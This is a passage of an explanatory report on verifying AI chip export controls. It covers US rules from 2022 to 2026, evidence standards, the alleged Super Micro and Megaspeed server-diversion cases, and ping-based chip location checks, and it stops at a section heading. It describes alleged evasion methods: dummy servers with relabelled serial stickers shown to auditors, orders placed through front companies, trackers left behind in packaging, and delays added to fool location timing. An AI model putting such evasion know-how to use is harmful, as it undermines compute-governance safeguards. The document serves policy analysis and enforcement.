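# Verifying Compliance with AI Compute and Export Restrictions, and Whether Evidence Standards Can Come First

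## What the restrictions cover and what has to be checked

Governments that want to limit what others can do with artificial intelligence mostly do so by restricting hardware. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor built for training or running AI models, and compute is the computing power these chips supply. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most capable AI chips, chiefly to keep them from Chinese companies and China's armed forces. These restrictions are export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad, or on certain foreign users and uses. Some researchers have proposed going further and limiting how much compute anyone may use to train a model.

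Each restriction requires verification, which means gathering and judging information to decide whether someone has kept or broken a rule. Officials often have to do this inside a country whose government does not want to help. They also need to know how much proof is enough to refuse a sale or prosecute a trader. People disagree about whether governments should settle these matters before they restrict anything, or can restrict now and work out the checking later.

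### Why governments control chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled staff as well as compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gave two reasons for governing compute in particular. The first is that leading models require a great deal of it. The compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010 and had grown by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. Running finished models for millions of users took even more compute than training them. The second reason is that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than information.

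A large cluster of chips is hard to hide. According to the paper, an AI supercomputer in early 2024 held tens of thousands of chips, drew as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and sat in a building that could cover several football fields. Chips are also easy to withhold, because a user must either possess a chip or rent time on one, and whoever holds the chip can deny others access. A published algorithm is much harder to restrict because anyone can copy it almost for free; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Chips are easier to control because so few companies make them. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification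 of Frontier AI*.

An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. Developers might also learn to spread training over many small sites. An inspector who finds a data centre does not thereby learn which models it runs, and most data centres also do other work. Chip controls regulate compute, which governments can measure, but compute is only a rough proxy for the model capabilities they worry about.

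### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and that whether an item needs a licence depends on why it is controlled and where it is going. The controls apply to the original export, to re-export from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country.

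A company that needs a licence to ship AI chips to a buyer typically submits an application that describes the chips, names the buyer and the buyer's owners, and explains what the buyer will do with the goods, according to the National Law Review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the bureau nine days to decide the case, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency bodies and, if necessary, to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting certain pauses.

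One such pause is for a pre-licence check, in which officials try to establish who the recipient is and whether the application is true. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account. An applicant facing denial receives the reasons, as far as national security allows, has 20 days to reply, and can appeal later. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. If the applicant lied to get the licence, it is void from the day it was issued.

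The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy for the destination. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the license unless the applicant overcomes the presumption, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Case-by-case review has no such default. The difference matters for evidence because, under the presumption, unclear facts count against the exporter.

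BIS has a small staff and budget for this work. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* put the licensing division at 218 employees for more than 30,000 applications a year, or nearly 140 each. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the bureau had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reported that the bureau asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, against $235 million the year before. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the bureau's head told Congress that officials under earlier administrations had rubber-stamped licences even for sensitive technologies, though he was defending the budget request and had some reason to describe the past as lax.

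### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment for making them. It updated the rules in October 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recounts that from 17 November 2023 the licence requirement also covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Exporters could no longer rely on the delivery address and had to find out who owned the buyer.

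In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the "AI diffusion rule". It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers, attached security conditions to some exports, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

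But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, held that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule and that the department had to submit it to Congress. Exporters were meanwhile unsure which older requirements still applied, so on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement on foreign subsidiaries was still in force.

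Policy towards China itself loosened in the meantime. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 there. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and other chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must meet several conditions, including that shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than half of that product's shipments to customers in the United States.

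Ten months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules elsewhere with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. The rule restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised place, user or use. The rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), two parts survived: worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and a licence exception for private companies that develop, make or store such chips for customers outside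 China and other arms-embargoed countries.

### Four questions for a verifier

These rules, and the proposals that go beyond them, require answers to four questions: where a chip is, who uses it, what it computes, and where a model's weights or outputs have gone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) distinguishes the first three as end-location, end-user and end-use verification.

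A data centre can pass one check and fail another. If an exporter lawfully sells a thousand H200s to a data centre in Malaysia, an inspector with a list of serial numbers may find every chip in its rack. But the inspector needs customer records to find out whether the owner rents the chips to a subsidiary of a Beijing company. Even complete records may not show whether that use is allowed, because the November 2026 rule exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. Someone then has to establish what the chips are computing. The customer could also train a model and send its valuable weights to China without moving any chips.

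Location and identity are generally easier to verify than use. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), which draws on a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes end use inside China as very difficult to verify. Owners can move chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and the Chinese state deliberately mixes civilian and military research. Weights and outputs are harder still because they are information and lack the physical properties that make chips controllable. US chip rules have had no separate control on weights since November 2026, but the issue remains in disputes over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

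### Monitoring, disclosure, auditing and verification

These words describe different activities, though writers on the subject often use them interchangeably. Monitoring means continuously collecting information. Cloud companies already meter each customer's compute usage for billing, and Tang and Tran point out that a provider could use the same meters to spot very large workloads. The meters record how much compute a customer used, but not whether the customer was entitled to use it.

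Disclosure means that a regulated party reports information about itself. A company applying to sell H200s to China must list the remote users that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The list helps investigators, but a dishonest applicant can leave a name off. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

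In an audit, someone independent checks records or objects against a stated requirement. For example, under the January 2026 rule, before H200s leave for China, a US laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test a sample it chooses from the batch and confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The test provides good evidence of what the chips are but none of where they go afterwards. The stop in the United States also allows the government to collect a 25% import tariff, and the Congressional Research Service cites press reports that this was widely understood to be the purpose of the stop.

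Verification draws on all of these to reach a judgement. Avellar defines it as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. For example, BIS would be verifying compliance if it compared an exporter's certified shipment figures with sales and customs records and concluded that exports to China had stayed under the 50% cap.

### What an evidence standard contains

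"A high degree of confidence" is a start, but two officials could interpret it very differently. An evidence standard leaves less room for interpretation by specifying in advance what evidence counts, how strong it must be, who judges it and what consequences follow. The table compares the six parts of an evidence standard with the conditions for selling H200s to China.

| Part of the standard | What it fixes | H200 licences under the January 2026 rule |
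|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement to prove or disprove | Several, among them chip performance, the 50% cap and screening of remote users |
| Admissible evidence | What the judge may consider | Certifications, supporting data and laboratory tests; BIS may confirm them by "any methods it deems appropriate" |
| Required strength | How sure the judge must be | Left to BIS |
| Tolerated errors | Acceptable rates of false alarms and misses | No rate set for BIS's own checks |
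| Judge | Who decides | BIS, with the reviewing departments |
| Consequence | What follows from the finding | Presumption of denial without the certifications; a void licence if they are false |

The rule is fairly complete on the claims, the judge and the consequences, but it mostly leaves out how strong the evidence must be and how much error is acceptable. Those omissions matter most when officials screen large numbers of chips. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips have been diverted, and that a test catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 900 diverted chips and 1,980 that were not diverted, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. An alarm from such a test is enough to justify an inspection, but not the loss of a licence or a prison sentence. The required strength of evidence therefore has to depend on the consequence, because a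 single standard would be too weak for some purposes and too strict for others.

### Three meanings of "first"

People who want evidence before restrictions may be asking for any of three things, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

They may want a working method to exist first. The January 2026 rule only partly meets that condition. Laboratories know how to measure a chip's performance, but Tang and Tran found the licence conditions difficult to audit once the chips are in China. BIS allowed the sales anyway, so a relaxation of controls can lack a working method as easily as a new restriction can.

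They may instead want all six parts of the standard settled in writing before anyone has to comply. US law does not require this, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. The November 2026 rule bound exporters on the day it was published, and BIS invited comments for the next 60 days.

Or they may want evidence first that the chips or models have done harm or are likely to. The 2018 Act requires less, since it covers exports that "could" contribute significantly to another country's military potential. BIS defended the November 2026 rule in similar terms, listing things that advanced models could support, from weapons development to cyber-espionage. A government may have good reason to act on a possibility when the stakes are high. It still needs just as much proof against a particular company,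 because evidence that a restriction is wise doesn't show that anyone has broken it.

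## The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases: checking by documents and inspections

When the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, it had no technical way to locate a chip after it was sold. Officials and companies relied on paperwork, company audits and occasional visits, and they mostly still do. Two cases that became public in 2026 show how these checks work and how people allegedly evaded them. In the first, prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer. The second is an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Prosecutors now say the two cases are linked. No trial has taken place, and apart from one guilty plea, the claims against the defendants remain allegations.

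### The records behind a server

Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC makes them. A manufacturer such as Super Micro then builds them into servers, often with eight chips in each. It sells the servers directly to large customers or through distributors and resellers. The end user installs them in a data centre and may rent them to others. At each step someone makes records, mostly for ordinary business reasons such as getting paid or clearing customs, and investigators later depend on these records.

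| Step | Records | What they can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Sales records, lists of approved partners and refused customers | Which companies received the chips first |
| Server manufacturer | Purchase orders, serial numbers, end-user statements, compliance reviews | Which machines went to which declared buyer |
| Exporter and shipper | Export filings, customs declarations, delivery papers | The declared destination and recipient |
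| Distributor or reseller | Invoices and onward sales records | The next buyer |
| End user | Data centre leases, electricity bills, customer contracts | Whether the buyer has somewhere to run the machines, and for whom |

The records become less reliable further down the table. An American manufacturer knows its own buyer but depends on that buyer to learn who comes next. Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of the "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia has an obvious interest in that view, but the difficulty is real. The people who supply the end-user documents usually also profit from the sale.

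### The charges over $2.5 billion of servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The export control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

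The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false papers presenting Company-1 as the end user to get the orders through Super Micro's internal approval. Nobody involved had a licence to send the servers to China.

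The $2.5 billion figure widely used to describe the smuggling case is the approximate value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantify the diversion only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China. For the rest of the period, they allege "massive quantities" but give no total.

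### What the auditors and inspectors saw

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1, and as its orders grew they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say that Chang and Company-1's executives managed the auditors' access. They say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for all the servers it was buying. AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the updated indictment also accuses Liaw of pressing compliance staff who had raised concerns to hurry their review.

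Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China by then. The defendants and their associates had allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, for the auditors to find in the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases.

The Commerce Department planned its own visit for December 2025, a post-shipment verification in which officials check whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, and then repacked the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this.

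Inspecting more servers would not necessarily have caught this. Suppose one server in ten in a warehouse is a fake. An inspector who picks 30 at random and tests each one properly has a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. If the inspector only reads the stickers, and the forger has put a correct sticker on every fake, the chance is zero whether the inspector checks 30 servers or 3,000. A proper test means opening the machine, or switching it on and reading the identity of the chips inside, which is hard to do in a warehouse full of boxed equipment. The boxes are a reason for suspicion, though, since few buyers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers and leave them in storage.

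The checks also came late. The alleged $510 million worth of servers left in the spring. The company's audit came about three months later, and the government's visit about seven months later. Even a perfect inspection would have found the loss long after the chips were in use.

Prosecutors describe an attempt to use the dummies to pass the Commerce inspection, but they do not say whether it worked or what first exposed the scheme. Their evidence includes the camera footage and messages from encrypted applications, but investigators may have obtained both after they became suspicious. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that Super Micro's compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme. The holds and audits suggest that the staff noticed something, but they would have had to prevail over a co-founder who sat on the board.

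Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the defendants had deceived the company and broken its policies, and that it had cut ties with them. Its independent directors opened their own investigation. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang remains a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export control laws. His plea is the best public evidence of a conspiracy, though it does not prove what anyone else did.

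### The alleged link to Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 the court unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and can add defendants and claims. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company, for conspiring with Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for Nvidia-equipped servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military.

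The fullest account of how the orders got through is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), from a newsroom that uses AI tools to produce its stories. In late February 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed had not become a customer because it could not pass these checks. Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If that is true, the compliance staff had correctly identified a risky buyer, which then got around them by ordering under another company's name. Customer checks therefore depend on the seller knowing who is behind an order.

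Prosecutors have not named Company-1, but it appears to be a different company from Megaspeed. Company-1 bought from Super Micro openly and submitted to its audits, while Megaspeed allegedly could not become a customer. The $2.5 billion of servers therefore did not necessarily go to Megaspeed.

Megaspeed is not a defendant either. It has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. On 9 December it denied any connection with the case, according to Kommersant's *Megaspeed ответила на обвинения США по делу о поставках серверов Nvidia* (2026). Shao is believed to be in China, and AP could not establish whether he had a lawyer. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers in early December that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the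 matter.

### The Megaspeed inquiry from 2024 to 2026

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) put its reported purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 chips. A four-day-old company has no accounts, customers or past conduct for a seller to examine, so the approval can have provided little evidence about Megaspeed.

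The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on 17 November, gives the official dates. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. Neither department has published what the agents found. The Justice Department afterwards took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive has since said that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

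Singapore was running its own investigation and asked the United States for help in September 2025, according to a timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in the timeline claim that Commerce paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request. On 12 November 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that it had received "limited information or assistance". Garekar's *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries discussed the case in Washington that week and agreed to keep talking. Singapore has been checking end users and documents for breaches of its own law, according to Wong's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

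Prosecutors often have good reason to keep evidence to themselves before they bring charges. But American agents have no police powers in Singapore, so they need the local authorities' help to enter a company's premises or question its staff. A government that receives little evidence in return may be less willing to help with the next check.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. BIS can list a company without proving a crime if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is involved, or is likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

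Each of these steps required different evidence and took a different amount of time. Nvidia could refuse to sell on suspicion alone and did so within weeks of the records request. The Entity List decision required reasonable cause and came 17 months after the visit to Megaspeed. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors have not yet put their case to a jury. BIS's rules do not require it to list a company as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so the timing was partly a matter of policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department had pushed for the listing but that "Commerce has the pen".

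Reuters has also traced the hardware through a credit registry run by China's central bank, where filings list equipment that companies pledge to secure loans. According to China Money Network's summary of the findings, *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), companies linked to Huang's family and associates had listed up to $270 million of AI servers and modules, much of it at one Shanghai data centre. One entry covered 128 eight-processor servers valued at up to $450,000 each.

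The filings do not show whether these servers contained banned chips, or when they entered China. The entry for the 128 servers gives their combined speed as 989 petaflops, or close to one petaflop per chip (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That speed fits two Nvidia chips equally well: the H100, which could not legally be sold in China without a licence after October 2022, and the H800, which Nvidia lawfully sold there until the rules changed in October 2023. Bloomberg's report more specifically identifies Blackwell chips, a newer generation, which two Chinese companies had installed at a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Megaspeed says that Huang left in August 2025, and the chips' presence does not by itself establish who brought them in.

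Megaspeed's contracts are also ambiguous. Internal records that Reuters reviewed show about $13.3 billion of computing deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba appears in them often, with agreements for computing capacity through 2028. Chinese companies could generally rent compute abroad before the November 2026 rule, so one would expect a lawful cloud business with Chinese customers to have contracts like these. The contracts might also provide cover for diversion, and telling the two apart requires knowing where the machines are.

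### BIS's other sources of information

Before November 2026, an ordinary company in Singapore or Malaysia could generally buy advanced AI chips without a US licence, so BIS had no application to review and no chance to make a pre-licence check. BIS would usually first look at the buyer after delivery, if at all, and it had to choose which of many sales to examine.

Analysts can start with trade data, including the declarations in which exporters state what they are shipping, its value and who will receive it. They can look for new companies placing very large orders, or for countries that import far more servers than their data centres could hold. These patterns can justify further investigation, but exporters may lie about the recipient, and customs categories often mix AI servers with other computers.

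BIS also receives tips from employees, competitors and other governments. Companies can voluntarily report their own violations, and BIS counts this in their favour when it sets a penalty. Self-disclosure is much more likely to reveal a mistake than a scheme run by senior people at the company.

End-use checks are the main way to test companies' claims, but they require the host government's consent. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the company on its Unverified List, which restricts exports to it. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. This policy at least specifies the consequence of missing evidence in advance, but it does not help when inspectors get in and someone shows them replicas of the equipment.

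American officials have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China, Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge. Some trackers were in the packaging and some inside the servers. A tracker can follow a shipment across borders without the cooperation of the buyer or the local government. But people in the smuggling trade told Reuters that they knew about the trackers and searched for them. A tracker in the packaging can also be separated from the server. In the Company-1 case, the smugglers allegedly moved the real servers into unmarked boxes and put replicas in Super Micro's packaging. A tracker in the original box could have kept reporting from a warehouse in Southeast Asia while the server was on its way to Shanghai.

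Electricity records would have been much harder to fake than a lease, which two people can forge, because the records would have had to show the power consumption of a large data centre. At $450,000 a server, the price recorded in the Shanghai filings, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought roughly 5,600 servers. An eight-chip server draws around 10 kilowatts when busy, so the servers would have needed some 55 megawatts, before cooling. Electricity records cannot be used to trace individual chips, and they would not expose a company that kept most of its servers and diverted the rest.

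BIS has few people to do this work. In mid-2025 it had a dozen officers overseas, and they covered all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 chips would fill about 17,000 eight-chip servers. A team that opened and tested 100 servers a day would need 170 working days, and it would know each server's location only on the day it was inspected. Supporters of remote location checks argue that such checks would cost far less per chip, and members of Congress have proposed requiring them in the Chip Security Act.

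The November joint statement gives a more favourable picture of enforcement. It reports that prosecutors under the second Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, and that penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The penalty figure covers all export control cases, so it is of little use for judging chip cases. The number of defendants is also hard to interpret, because better investigation and more smuggling would each increase it.

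### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and published estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Another estimate is more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined.

Models of this kind start from detected cases. An analyst uses court papers and news reports to work out how many chips each case involved, often by dividing a sum of money by the price of a server. The analyst then discounts doubtful cases, removes duplicates, and divides the total by the share of all smuggling that detected cases probably represent. None of these inputs is known exactly, so the analyst gives each a range and runs the calculation thousands of times with different values. The analyst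 reports the middle result as the main estimate and the spread of results as its uncertainty range.

The Company-1 case shows how much the estimates depend on their inputs. If every server the company bought went to China, at $450,000 per server, the case accounts for about 44,000 chips, or a tenth of the 450,000 chips. Counting only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically allege went to China gives about 9,000. Newer servers cost more than $450,000, which would lower both figures.

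The share of smuggling that is detected matters even more, but there is little evidence about it. Suppose the detected cases add up to 100,000 chips. If half of all smuggling is detected, the true total is 200,000, and if a tenth is detected, it is a million. Detected cases are also a poor sample, because large schemes leave more invoices and involve more people who might talk, while a careful smuggler with a few hundred chips may never appear in the data. Cases also take time to become public. Prosecutors did not announce charges over Company-1's 2024 and 2025 purchases until March 2026, so an estimate from mid-2025 could not have used that case.

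Megaspeed presents the same difficulty on a larger scale, even though officials visited its servers in June 2025. An analyst who believed that the company had diverted all of its reported 136,000 chips would add that number to the detected total. If the analyst also thought that half of smuggling was detected, they would double the total, so Megaspeed would add 272,000 chips to their estimate of all smuggling. An analyst who accepted Megaspeed's denial would add none.

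## Locating chips by signal timing

Estimates of how many chips Megaspeed diverted can range from none to all of them because outsiders do not know where its chips are. Ping-based location verification can check a chip's location remotely, as often as needed. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which sets a maximum distance between them. This method can often show that a chip is not in China, but it is much worse at showing that a chip is there, which limits what officials can do with the results.

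### How a check works

Most later proposals build on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Whoever runs the checks first sets up "landmark" servers in known places, for example by renting machines in existing data centres. Each check then has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
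2. The chip signs the number with a private key held inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and tests the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

A private key is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature was made with it without learning the secret. Attestation is a signed statement about a device's identity or state, and recent Nvidia chips can already produce one. The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise an owner could record a chip's replies in Singapore, ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer behind to play them back.

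An AI chip usually cannot handle network traffic itself, so the server's main processor carries its messages. Several landmarks time the same chip, and each repeats the measurement. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest. Congestion can slow a reply, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on distance.

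### What the reply time proves

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. It must be within 500 km of the server, and the true distance is somewhat less because the 5 milliseconds include the time the chip spent signing. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km away.

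A cautious verifier might allow for radio and satellite signals, which travel faster than signals in fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond. That raises the distance limit to 150 km per millisecond of round trip, or 750 km in this example, which still excludes Shenzhen. No signal can travel faster, so a smuggler can't defeat this check by improving their network.

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can add delay to its replies but cannot remove it, and a later reply only widens the area where the chip might be. A decoy computer in Singapore does not help either, because it lacks the key and has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which again takes at least 26 milliseconds.

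A slow reply, on the other hand, proves almost nothing about where a chip is. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled about 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. It also cites an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which is long enough for a reply to have come from anywhere on Earth. The average between Seoul and Bratislava is slightly shorter, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

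A ping check can therefore confirm that a chip is somewhere permitted, but can rarely show that it is somewhere prohibited. Placing a chip in Shenzhen by timing would require a landmark in or near the city to receive a fast reply, and a smuggler can prevent that by adding a delay. A failed check usually means only that the chip has not been shown to be somewhere permitted. Its owner may be hiding it or may have a slow internet connection.

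### Strict limits and honest owners

How often an honest owner would fail the test depends on how the verifier converts time into distance. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum is the most secure choice, but IAPS tried it on real ping data and concluded that chips close to a landmark might fail more than half the time to prove they are nearby. That was a rough experiment with existing servers, and a purpose-built network should do better. The result still suggests that the most secure version of the test would raise far too many false alarms without many well-placed landmarks.

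The number of landmarks needed varies by region. If the aim is only to show that a chip is outside restricted countries, a few landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, a landmark might cover only one large city. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, so a chip in Seoul must reply to a local landmark in under 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao, or under 4 with the stricter limit. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a chip there must reply in less than 1 millisecond. Owners near such borders would need unusually accurate checks, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also points out.

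The alternative is to have landmarks ping one another across known distances, measure how far signals typically get in a given time, and use that instead of the physical limit. This calibration produces much narrower estimates. The design note cites research that located computers to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar results in the United States with 450. IAPS mentions algorithms with a median error below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful and well placed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

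But a calibrated estimate is easier to fool than one based only on the speed of light, because it assumes that a smuggler's connection is no faster than a typical one. A private line can be faster, which makes the chip look closer to a landmark than it is. An owner can also shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others, although this takes more skill than slowing every reply equally. Someone who broke into the landmarks could make them report false times. Most academic work on locating computers does not consider an owner who is trying to deceive the system, so the published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work against smugglers.

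Whether that matters depends on who the smuggler is. IAPS expects even an imperfect check to deter a company that would suffer badly if caught. It thinks the check would probably also deter a front company that wants to stay hidden, since the company's false readings would have to look plausible every time. A government that does not mind being caught could defeat the check, though doing so for thousands of chips would add to its costs. The paper compares the method to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

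### Why the key has to stay in the chip

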